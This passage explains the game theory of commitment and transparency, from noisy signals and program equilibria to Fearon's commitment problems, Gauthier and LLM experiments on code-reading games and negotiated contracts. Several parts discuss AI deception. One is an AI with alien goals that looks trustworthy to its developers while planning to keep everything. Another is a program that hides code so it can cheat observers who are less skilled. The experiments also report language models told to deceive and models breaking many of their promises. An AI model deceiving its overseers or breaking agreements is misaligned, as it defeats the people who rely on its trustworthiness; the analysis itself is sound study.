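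These results are relevant to Ben's inspection of Ann's code, which also takes effort. If he becomes so confident in her that he stops checking, he gives her a reason to change the code.

### How much error can two keepers tolerate?

In Bagwell's game, the follower loses nothing by ignoring the signal, because the leader cannot see the follower's policy. The situation changes if each party gets a signal about the other's whole policy, including how it responds to signals. If Ann chooses to ignore what she learns about Ben and break their agreement, that choice is part of her policy, so Ben's signal may reveal it.

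Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed on a split. Each can keep it or break it:

| | Ben keeps | Ben breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ann breaks** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. A party that keeps the split loses 1 and gives the other party 3, whatever the other party does. A "keeper" keeps the split if its signal indicates that the other party is a keeper, and breaks it otherwise. Each signal is wrong with probability e, independently of the other signal.

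When two keepers meet, each keeps the split with probability 1 − e. Each therefore pays 1 and receives 3 with that probability, for an expected payoff of 2(1 − e). A party that always breaks the split pays nothing, and receives 3 only when the keeper misreads it, for an expected payoff of 3e. Being a keeper is at least as good if

2(1 − e) ≥ 3e

so e can be as high as 0.4. A signal that is only somewhat better than a coin toss is enough.

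The limit is lower if the gain from breaking the split is larger. If a party gets 9 for breaking the split alone and −7 when only the other party breaks it, each of two keepers still expects 2(1 − e), but a party that always breaks it expects 9e. The highest tolerable error rate is then 2/11, or about 18%.

| Error rate | Chance that both keepers keep the split | Keeper's payoff | Breaker's payoff, if cheating pays 3 | Breaker's payoff, if cheating pays 9 |
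|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.9 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 81% | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 36% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Keeping the split can thus be stable even when it is far from reliable. At the 40% limit, neither party gains by becoming a breaker, but they both keep the split only 36% of the time.

The two kinds of mistake have different effects. Let f be the probability that a party misreads a keeper as a breaker, and m the probability that it misreads a breaker as a keeper. The condition becomes

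2(1 − f) ≥ 3m

The parties can miss up to two-thirds of breakers and still deter cheating, provided they never misread a keeper. If they misread half of the keepers, they can miss at most one-third of breakers. False alarms waste value directly, and they also weaken the deterrent, because a party that expects to be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating.

Ann's incentive depends mainly on how well Ben reads her. If she never misread him, she would do better by always breaking the split only if he misread her more than a third of the time. A party that wants others to rely on it therefore has a reason to make its policy easy to read.

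Even with good signals, the parties may not become keepers. If Ben always breaks the split, Ann does best to always break it too, because as a keeper she would sometimes misread him and get −1. When the error rate is below the limit, it is stable for both parties to be keepers and also stable for both to always break the split.

### Unequal splits need better signals

In the well example, where each party gets 50 if both share and 30 if both grab, the same calculation gives an error-rate limit of about 32%. At an error rate of 10%, two keepers expect 48.9 each, while a party that always grabs expects 35.

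If the parties agree to split the 100 units unequally and the payoffs from grabbing stay the same, the party with the smaller share has less to lose from a failed agreement. Its incentive therefore determines how much error the parties can tolerate.

| Smaller share | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 32% |
| 40 | 22% |
| 35 | 15% |
| 32 | 8% |

With perfect signals, any split that gives both parties more than 30 can be stable, as in the earlier result on programs that read each other's code. As the signals get worse, the stable range narrows, because noise rules out splits that leave one party with little reason to cooperate. Here the range narrows around the equal split because the well is symmetric. If Ben could guarantee himself more than Ann could guarantee herself, it would narrow around a split that favoured him.

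### Deviations that leave no trace

Besides being a keeper or always breaking the split, Ann could write a program that behaves like a keeper but breaks the split in one in ten of the cases where a keeper would keep it. With an error rate of 10%, this saves her 0.09 on average. Ben's cooperation is worth 3 to her, so she gains from the change unless it raises his probability of breaking the split by at least 3 percentage points. In the version where cheating yields 9, the change saves her 0.63, and his probability would have to rise by 7 points. Ben's signal therefore has to respond to small deviations as well as large ones.

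Duclaux and colleagues work out what happens when a party can change its program without changing how the other party models it. They model partial transparency by giving each program a set of probabilities for what the other program might be. The other program determines these probabilities, but two different programs can produce the same ones. A party has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every set of probabilities that program might receive, and every action, there is a replacement program that looks the same to the other party and takes that action when given those probabilities.

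If both parties can deviate undetectably, programs that do not randomise can sustain only the outcomes that would be stable if neither party could observe anything. Suppose Ann and Ben have submitted a stable pair of programs, but Ann's action is not her best response to Ben's. She can switch to a program that looks the same to Ben's but takes a better action. Ben's program receives the same information, so it acts as before and Ann gains, which contradicts the assumption that the pair was stable. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so each party's action must be a best response to the other's.

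At the well, this means that both grab, even if only one of them has undetectable deviations. If only Ann has them, she must be grabbing in any stable outcome, because grabbing is her best response to whatever Ben does. Ben then gets 10 if he shares. He could get at least 30 by submitting a program that always grabs, so he grabs too. If Ann wants Ben to share, she has to give up her ability to deceive him.

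How often a signal is wrong can therefore matter less than what it responds to. Two keepers can tolerate a signal that is wrong 40% of the time, because becoming a breaker still makes a bad reading more likely. A perfect meter on Ann's main pump does not support restraint if she has a second pump that the meter doesn't measure.

Duclaux and colleagues also give a simple way to rule out undetectable deviations. For deviations to be undetectable, every group of programs that look alike to Ben must contain at least one program for each action Ann might want to take. If Ann has two actions and can choose among eight programs, this condition fails when Ben can sort her programs into more than four groups. Sharing may still be unstable in that case, because Ann might be able to disguise the profitable deviation even if she cannot disguise most others.

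The theorem is less of a problem for splits that are stable by themselves. In Nash's demand game, for example, if the parties demand 65 and 35, neither gains by changing its demand, so they can keep to this split without observing each other's programs. They do need to observe them when a party could gain by taking more than its share.

### A test with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues also tested cases between total secrecy and full transparency. They used eight programs and the payoffs from the first version of the keeper example: 2 each if both cooperate, 3 for defecting alone, −1 for being cheated, and 0 if both defect. One program always cooperates and another always defects. Four decide by running the other program against unconditional cooperators or defectors. The remaining two are DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will, and its counterpart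 CupodBot.

With partial transparency, a program has only probabilities for which of the eight programs it is facing. It works out what it would do against each of them and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. If the total is at least its "caution" level, it cooperates. At a caution level of 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to facing a program it would cooperate with.

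Transparency measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the uncertainty about the other program's identity the signal removes. Duclaux and colleagues used behavioural signals, which tend to mix up programs that act alike, and syntactic signals, which tend to mix up programs whose code looks alike. They calculated every equilibrium at each combination of transparency and caution. They also simulated populations that started with random mixtures of the programs, in which the more successful programs became more common.

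Full cooperation first appeared at these levels of transparency:

| Caution level | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation emerges abruptly as behavioural transparency rises. At a caution level of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, both programs defect in every equilibrium. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, the populations ended up defecting, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled among several programs and both parties cooperated only about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, as it does for keepers.

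A program that requires certainty cooperates only when there is full transparency. DupocBot cannot be exploited when it can read the other program, but a less cautious version that relies on probabilities can misidentify the other program.

These thresholds do not carry over to other settings, even ones with the same payoffs. If keepers and breakers are equally likely, a signal that errs 40% of the time removes only about 3% of the uncertainty about which one the other party is. That was enough to make keepers stable, whereas cautious programs in this test needed a transparency of 0.48 or more. The keeper's signal is about the one distinction that matters, and a keeper acts on it without requiring stronger evidence. Most of the information in a signal about a program's identity may concern differences that do not affect the outcome.

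The test also limited the parties to eight programs, so nobody could write a new one designed to resemble a cooperator. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that each single out one of the others for defection, the share of populations that reached full cooperation under full transparency fell from 100% to 97.5%. The results of some pairings depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be, and the thresholds in the table assume one answer. With the other answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperation also appears at some low levels of transparency and disappears between those levels and the high ones.

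The game is also a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than a division of resources. Both parties cooperate in only one outcome, which treats them equally. The test therefore provides some evidence about whether parties will honour a split they already accept, but none about whether greater transparency would help them choose one.

### Cooperating with similar policies

A party may not need to know much about the other's policy if it can tell how similar that policy is to its own. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies policies that receive a single number measuring how different the two policies are. In the paper's simplest example, each policy consists of a threshold. It cooperates if the number it receives is no greater than the threshold, and otherwise it defects.

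In this Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives the other party 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each party therefore gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each party perceives a difference equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus a separately drawn random error between 0 and 1.

If both thresholds are 1, the gap between them is 0, so the perceived difference never exceeds 1 and both parties always cooperate. Suppose Ann lowers her threshold to 0.9 so that she can defect more. This creates a gap of 0.1, which adds 0.1 to the difference each party perceives. Ann now cooperates only if her random error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. Ben's threshold is still 1, so he cooperates if his error is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. Ann gains 0.2 from her own defections and loses 0.3 from Ben's, so her expected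 payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

In general, if Ann lowers her threshold by δ, she defects 2δ of the time and Ben defects δ of the time. Cooperation is stable if she loses at least as much from his defections as she gains from hers, which is true here if cooperating gives the other party at least 2. For this to work, each party only needs to know how far the other's policy is from their own.

The parties can also get stuck at lower levels of cooperation. In this example, any equal pair of thresholds between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. If both thresholds are 0.5, for instance, each party cooperates half the time. Any pair of thresholds at or below 0 is also an equilibrium, and both parties then always defect. The level of cooperation also depends on how the errors are distributed. If cooperating gives the other party exactly 2 and the errors follow a bell curve, equilibrium thresholds cannot be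 above the curve's peak, so the parties cooperate at most half the time.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of how much the parties differ can support any outcome that gives each party at least what the other cannot prevent it from getting. The range of outcomes is roughly the same as when programs can read each other's code. Whoever designs the measure could therefore use it to favour one side. The researchers also prove that the range narrows if the measure meets some intuitive conditions, such as rating exact copies as the most similar. Under these conditions, symmetric games in which each party's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff have only one best equilibrium, and it gives both parties the same payoff.

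This is one of the few results on transparency that helps to choose a split, but it depends on the parties being in the same position. Ben controls a reservoir and Ann can only pay him, so it isn't obvious how her policy could be a copy of his. Someone would first have to decide which price for the water counts as treating both sides alike, which is what Ann and Ben disagree about.

Learning parties may fail to find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. In experiments with more complicated policies, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues had two policies take turns learning the best response to each other. Policies that started out random generally ended up defecting. A random policy has no tendency to cooperate with similar policies, so the other has no reason to become similar to it. The researchers also tried first training the policies to cooperate with copies of themselves and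 defect against randomly generated policies. When these policies then learned from each other, they reached equilibria in which they partly cooperated, even though each was pursuing its own payoff.

### Believing in a resemblance

Parties who think they are alike might cooperate without any signal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised learning agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in their world. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates.

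This conclusion depends on a disputed view of rational choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. On the causal view, Ann's choice cannot change what a copy of her does in another room, so she should defect whatever she expects the copy to do. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for agents of this kind. The dispute does not arise when the other player is a program that reads Ann's code, because her choice of program then affects what the other program does.

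Even on the evidential view, Ann and Ben have to resemble each other fairly closely for Ann to do at least as well by keeping the split as by breaking it. Let r be the probability Ann assigns to Ben making the same choice as her, whichever choice she makes. With the payoffs from the keeper example, she expects 2r − (1 − r) if she keeps the split and 3(1 − r) if she breaks it, so keeping it is at least as good if r is at least 2/3. The threshold rises to 8/9 with a payoff of 9 for cheating and −7 for being cheated. In the well example, it is 7/9.

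Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour relates to that of others. The proof assumes that each agent initially gives some weight to the true description of the world, including itself and the other agents. The agents they construct meet this requirement in theory by considering every world a computer could simulate. These agents give more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions. A world with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents, so they start out expecting other agents to resemble them to some degree.

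They also define a stricter equilibrium, in which the agents respond to the similarities that really exist, but the convergence result covers only the subjective version. The difference matters if Ann keeps a split because she wrongly thinks Ben reasons as she does. If he breaks it, she gets −1 and he gets 3. A keeper's signal creates at least some chance of catching a breaker, but Ann's belief that they are alike gives Ben no reason to resemble her. And if both always keep the split, she may never find out whether he would have kept it had she broken it.

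Believing that they think alike could also help the parties agree on a split, at least when they are in the same position. Suppose Ann and Ben each name a share of 100, get nothing if the shares add up to more than 100, and each believe that the other will name the same number. Each does best to name 50. But in the earlier example of 200 units of water, of which Ben can use only 100, "the same" could mean the same amount or the same fraction of what each can use. If Ann expects Ben to claim the same fraction as she does, while Ben expects Ann to claim the same amount as he does, they will again claim more water than there is, even though each believes that the other thinks as they do.

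## Whether predictability can do the work of enforcement

Ann and Ben could agree on a split, predict each other perfectly, and still end up fighting, because predicting what Ben will do doesn't bind him to do something else. A court can change his behaviour by penalising him for breaking his word. If Ann accurately predicts that he will break it, she only gains a reason not to deal with him.

### When accurate prediction leads to a fight

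Political scientists face a similar puzzle about war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) points out that both sides lose something by fighting, so both would always have been better off agreeing to the same result without a war. The absence of a world government explains why states can fight, but not why they fail to find a deal that both prefer to war.

Fearon finds two explanations for war convincing. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which at least one side would have an incentive to break any deal that both prefer to war. He finds it less convincing that states fight because some things cannot be divided, since they can usually take turns, draw lots or compensate each other.

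Better prediction would help states that misjudge each other's strength, but it does not solve a commitment problem. Suppose Ann and Ben both claim a spring that will yield 100 this year and 100 next year, and then run dry. If they fight, the winner takes all the remaining water. Ann's chance of winning is 0.8 this year but will fall to 0.2 next year, when guards Ben has hired arrive. Whoever wins, each of them would lose 20 by fighting this year or 10 by fighting next year.

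| | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight this year over 200 | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Fight next year over the remaining 100 | 10 | 70 | 80 |

If they keep the peace this year, Ben will be able to get 70 next year by fighting, so he will leave Ann at most 30 then. Even if he gives her all of this year's water, she gets at most 130 in total. She can get 140 by attacking now, so she attacks, and the fight wastes 40.

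An enforceable agreement could prevent this. If it gave Ann 150 over the two years and Ben 50, she would be 10 better off than after a fight, and he would be 30 better off. But Ann can get 150 only if Ben leaves her 50 next year. He would like to commit to that now but can't, and next year he will have no reason to leave her more than 30.

Nobody in this example misjudged anything, and a mistake could have prevented the fight. If Ann had thought Ben was more likely than not to leave her 50 instead of 30, she would have expected more than 140 from peace. She would then have ended up with 130 and regretted trusting him, but no water would have gone to waste.

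Ben could also avoid the fight if he had savings. He could give Ann all of this year's water and 40 of his own money, which would match what she would get from a fight, without promising anything about next year. The problem arises because, without savings, he can pay her enough only later, when he will no longer want to.

Fearon argues that a declining state starts a preventive war because its rising rival cannot commit itself to keep making concessions once it is strong. The rival's growth alone does not explain the attack, because the rival would rather make concessions than be attacked while it is weak. Fearon also traces pre-emptive wars and some wars over strategic territory to commitment problems. For example, a state that gives up a hill to avoid a war may make its rival strong enough to demand the next hill.

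### The case that predictability is enough

If Ann could see that Ben was the kind of person who would leave her 50 next year even though he could get away with leaving her 30, he would get 50 instead of the 20 he can expect from a fight. Some philosophers and decision theorists think rational agents can solve commitment problems this way.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that it is rational to be a "constrained maximiser", someone who carries out a fair joint plan even when they would gain more by breaking it, provided they expect others to do the same. He assumed that people can partly see each other's dispositions and will refuse to cooperate with anyone they expect to cheat. A constrained maximiser therefore gets opportunities to cooperate that a cheat does not. Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

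Ann doesn't need to read Ben perfectly for this to work. Let k be the probability that she keeps the peace if he is going to leave her 50, and c the probability that she keeps it if he is going to leave her 30. He expects 20 + 30k if he is honest and 20 + 50c if he is a cheat. Honesty is at least as good if

c ≤ 0.6k

If Ann is equally likely to misread an honest person and a cheat, she has to be right at least 62.5% of the time.

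Gauthier also limited what people can bring to the bargain. They may not make others worse off than they would have been without any dealings, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. This limit resembles the "no dealings" baseline for identifying threats. It rules out destroying Ann's harvest but allows Ben to keep his own water. Like that baseline, it is less helpful for a spring that nobody owns.

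Logical decision theories offer another way to justify keeping the agreement. According to these theories, you should choose as if you were deciding what your decision procedure does everywhere, including in other people's predictions of you. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open box. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both gets you $1,000 more, but people who take both usually find the closed box empty. A logical decision theorist takes only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

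Next year, Ben will face a similar choice. Under causal decision theory, he should leave Ann as little as he can, because nothing he does then can change her earlier decision to keep the peace. If he follows logical decision theory instead, he will reason that Ann kept the peace because she predicted his choice, and that she would have attacked someone who was going to cheat, so he will leave her 50. If Ann can predict this, they can avoid the fight without a court, even if they never meet again.

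### Why accurate predictions may not be enough

This argument gives Ben a reason to pay only if Ann's decision really depends on what he is going to do. Logical decision theorists do not value cooperation for its own sake. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, they defect, because the rock will do the same thing whatever they choose. (They might spare the rock if they expected to meet mostly agents who punish people for exploiting rocks.)

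A prediction based on what people generally do can be accurate without depending on the individual's choice in this way, but then it gives no individual a reason to act as predicted. Suppose 90% of Ann's neighbours keep their promises, so she trusts everyone. She is right 90% of the time, well above the 62.5% in the earlier calculation. But because she trusts everyone, Ben will have peace this year whether he plans to be honest or to cheat, so k and c are both 1 and he does better by cheating.

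The same objection applies to the hope that a powerful AI system with alien goals would share the universe with humanity as part of a bargain. Suppose its developers do not fully understand how it makes decisions, but they think there is a 50% chance it will give humanity half of everything if they release it. They might release it because they expect less from the next system. But a system that planned to keep everything would have looked the same to them, and they would have released it too, so the system has nothing to gain by sharing.

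A party can gain more by seeming easy to read than by actually being easy to read. It could also treat observers differently depending on how perceptive they are. For instance, it could hide an obscure component in its code and cooperate only with observers skilled enough to find it. A less skilled observer would see a mostly trustworthy program and could not tell that it would cheat.

These objections show that an agent can follow logical decision theory and still cheat people who don't understand the agent well enough, but not that the theory gives bad advice. In the case of AI, people who could verify that a system would keep such a bargain might not need the bargain, since they might know enough to build a system that helped them unconditionally.

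### Objections to Gauthier

Gauthier's step from the claim that it is rational to have a disposition to the claim that it is rational to act on it is also open to doubt. Suppose an eccentric offers Ben a fortune to take a pill that will make him want to smash his own windows whenever he hears a bell. It may be rational to take the pill. But once he has the money and the bell rings, it is hard to see why it would be rational to smash the windows. A logical decision theorist can distinguish this from the case of the spring, where Ann kept the peace because of what she predicted Ben would do. The eccentric paid Ben for taking the pill, whatever he did afterwards.

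Another difficulty is that Gauthier asks people to keep terms they never agreed to but would have reached in a suitable negotiation, and those terms depend on which negotiation we imagine. If Ann and Ben bargained over the spring this year, Nash's solution would give her 160 and him 40. If they bargained before knowing which of them would be stronger first, their positions would be symmetric and they would get 100 each. Even if Ann can see that Ben is firmly committed to the equal split, she still attacks, because 100 is less than the 140 she can get by fighting. Updateless agents likewise have to decide how much of what they know to set aside.

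Gauthier expected constrained maximisers to discourage exploitation by refusing to cooperate with exploiters. This works only if exploiters have more to gain from cooperation than from exploitation. Constrained maximisers also have a reason to do the minimum needed to win other people's trust, and to appear more trustworthy than they are if they can get away with it.

Predictability doesn't protect people who have nothing to offer. If Ann could never win a fight and had nothing Ben wanted except the water, he would lose nothing by being openly disposed to take it all. She could predict exactly what he would do and still be unable to stop him. Gauthier's theory gives Ben a reason to restrain himself only towards people whose cooperation he needs. He may still treat Ann well if he cares about her, but then she is protected by his concern rather than by his predictability.

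### Repeated play and reputation

People often keep agreements without a court or any special insight into each other's character, because they expect to meet again. At the shared well, each party gets 50 a season if both share and 30 if both grab, while someone who grabs alone gets 80. Suppose Ann and Ben share until one of them grabs, after which both grab every season. A party that grabs gains 30 once and then loses 20 in every later season. If δ is the probability that there will be another season, sharing is at least as good if

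50 ≥ 80(1 − δ) + 30δ

so δ has to be at least 60%. If one party's share is only 40, the figure rises to 80%, and at 35 it rises to 90%. As with noisy signals, an unequal split is harder to sustain.

Repeated interaction combines features of prediction and enforcement. Ann predicts Ben's behaviour partly from what he has done before, and her ability to stop cooperating gives him a reason to behave well. She needs to find out what he did and be able to respond, but she does not need to read his policy.

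This doesn't help them at the spring, because there is no third year in which Ann could punish Ben. Even if there were, his guards would still make him the stronger party. But his reputation with other people might restrain him. He gains 20 by leaving Ann 30 instead of 50, and 40 if he can force her down to 10. If he would lose more than 40 in other dealings by becoming known as a cheat, he will keep the agreement. When discussing private information, Fearon makes a similar exception for states that expect enough encounters of the same kind to make a reputation worth building.

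Honest mistakes can lower both players' payoffs in repeated play. Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit for tat at the well, so each copies what the other seemed to do last season. If Ann wrongly thinks that Ben grabbed, she grabs next season, he grabs the season after that, and they keep alternating until one of them makes another mistake. If each misreads the other with the same small probability, then in the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of sharing and grabbing. Their average payoff falls from 50 to 42.5, however rare the mistakes are. More forgiving strategies reduce this loss but make it easier to get away with grabbing.

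### Comparing the three methods

| Problem | Outside enforcement | Readable policy | Repeated play and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shifts after the deal | Works if the enforcer can still overrule the stronger party | Works if others can see in advance that the party will keep its word once it is stronger | Works if the stronger party still has enough to lose |
| Hidden actions | The enforcer can punish only what someone can prove | Can prevent them, unless the relevant part of the policy is also hidden | Others can punish only what they find out about |
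| A party changes its policy | The agreement still binds it | Fails if the change comes after others have read the policy | Others can respond after they notice |
| Honest error | A court can hear both sides and order compensation, but may also be wrong | A misreading can prevent a good deal or permit a bad one | A misreading can start a cycle of retaliation |
| A party is too weak to retaliate | The enforcer can protect it | No protection unless the stronger party needs its cooperation | No protection unless others care how the stronger party treats it |

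Prediction has an advantage over enforcement when nobody can observe compliance. In a secret ballot, neither Schelling's politician nor a court can check how someone voted, but the politician could still rely on a voter whose honesty he could see beforehand. He would have to read the voter's policy well enough to rule out deviations that nobody could detect later, and the voter must not change that policy before casting the ballot.

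Enforcement has the advantage when a party's interests change. A court does not need to know what kind of person Ben is, as long as it can make him pay. But Ann now has to predict what the court will do instead of what Ben will do, so enforcement helps her only if the court is more reliable than he is. If the judge can be bribed by Ben or intimidated by his guards, the contract is worth no more than Ben's promise.

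### Tests with programs written by language models

Researchers have recently used language models to test some of these ideas, because the models can write programs and read those written by others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well 12 models could predict a program's behavior. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

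The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models were less accurate on programs that made random choices, which is a potential problem for graded refusal. The test also involved only one simple opponent. Ann needs to predict how Ben's program will treat hers, which may be much harder.

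Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the programs played a game for ten rounds and could read each other's code. Between stages, each agent saw its opponent's last program and the results, then wrote a new program. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoffs, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive when it helped.

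The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents were only moderately exploited. But the programs used each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to past behaviour. Their cooperation therefore seems to come more from repeated play than from reading each other's code. The experiment did not include one-off games, which could separate the two effects.

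The results also depended on the game. The researchers used the average payoffs to simulate populations in which more successful types of agent became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were stable. In the other game, players collected coins on a grid, and a player lost two points whenever the opponent took a coin of that player's colour. The agents that simply maximised their payoffs took over in this game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner caution that they studied only two-player games with full access to the code, and that the models may have learned well-known strategies from their training data.

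In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini write a program for one player in response to the other player's code, then revise it using error messages and the results of play. The two players took turns. In three small games, they quickly found the best joint outcome. In a harder task, collecting food together on a grid, their performance was unstable and fell in the later stages.

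In all of these games, the players' interests were aligned, so neither could gain by breaking an agreement. The results suggest that reading code can help parties coordinate, but they provide no evidence about whether it can stop them from cheating. The model read the other player's code when writing each program, but the finished programs did not read each other during play, so they were not conditional commitments like those in a program equilibrium.

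### Tests with negotiated contracts

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem closer to Ann and Ben's. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each move uses up a chip of the matching colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and both have two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and otherwise gets nothing.

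Players can promise to pay for some of each other's future moves, but they can later refuse. The researchers tested six language models on 80 boards, mostly with each model playing against itself, and told them to care only about their own scores. The models broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku-4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba.

In other versions, the players could first negotiate a contract. One kind specified in code which player would supply the chips for which squares, and the game transferred them automatically. Another covered the same matters in ordinary language, and a separate model judged whether each move fell under the agreement. Under a third kind, a player earned points if its partner finished.

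| Contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
| Points for finishing | 78% | 62% |
| Squares, in ordinary language | 75% | 57% |
| Squares, in code | 89% | 79% |

The ordinary-language contracts failed because they often did not cover all the squares the players needed, and the players then made too few further trades, often citing the contract as the reason. Bad judging was not the cause, since the judge made only three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves. Enforcement helped only when the players also dealt with what the contract had left out.

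On boards where one player could finish alone but the other needed help, contracts in code raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Contracts about points were often more one-sided. In a separate comparison using GPT-4.1, greater transparency about the situation helped the stronger player get more points in return for its cooperation. It negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions and chips, but only 5.1 when they could not.

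A few boards also reproduced the problem of shifting power. If one player controls the squares next to the goal, it may stop needing its partner once it has secured its own route, just as Ben stops needing Ann's goodwill once his guards arrive. Players in this position broke 30% of their promises about these squares when they had no contract, and 21% when a contract gave them a stake in whether their partner finished.

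Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the 20 boards where neither player could finish without the other. The highest possible joint score was 140.

| First and second player | Promises kept by each, without a contract | Joint score without a contract | Joint score with a contract in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku-4.5 | 78% and 100% | 130 | 120 |
| Haiku-4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 100% and 70% | 134 | 120 |
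| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 27% and 0% | 8 | 101 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 6% and 79% | 55 | 114 |

Enforcement made a large difference when one player was unreliable. When both players kept most of their promises, they did slightly better without it. Each score is an average over only 20 games, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The experiment compares enforced contracts with promises that the players could break. It does not test whether reading each other's policies could replace enforcement, but the games between GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B show what prediction alone could have achieved. When Qwen-3-30B moved first, it often used GPT-4.1's help to reach the goal and then stopped helping GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 had predicted this, it could have refused to help, but then neither player would have reached the goal.
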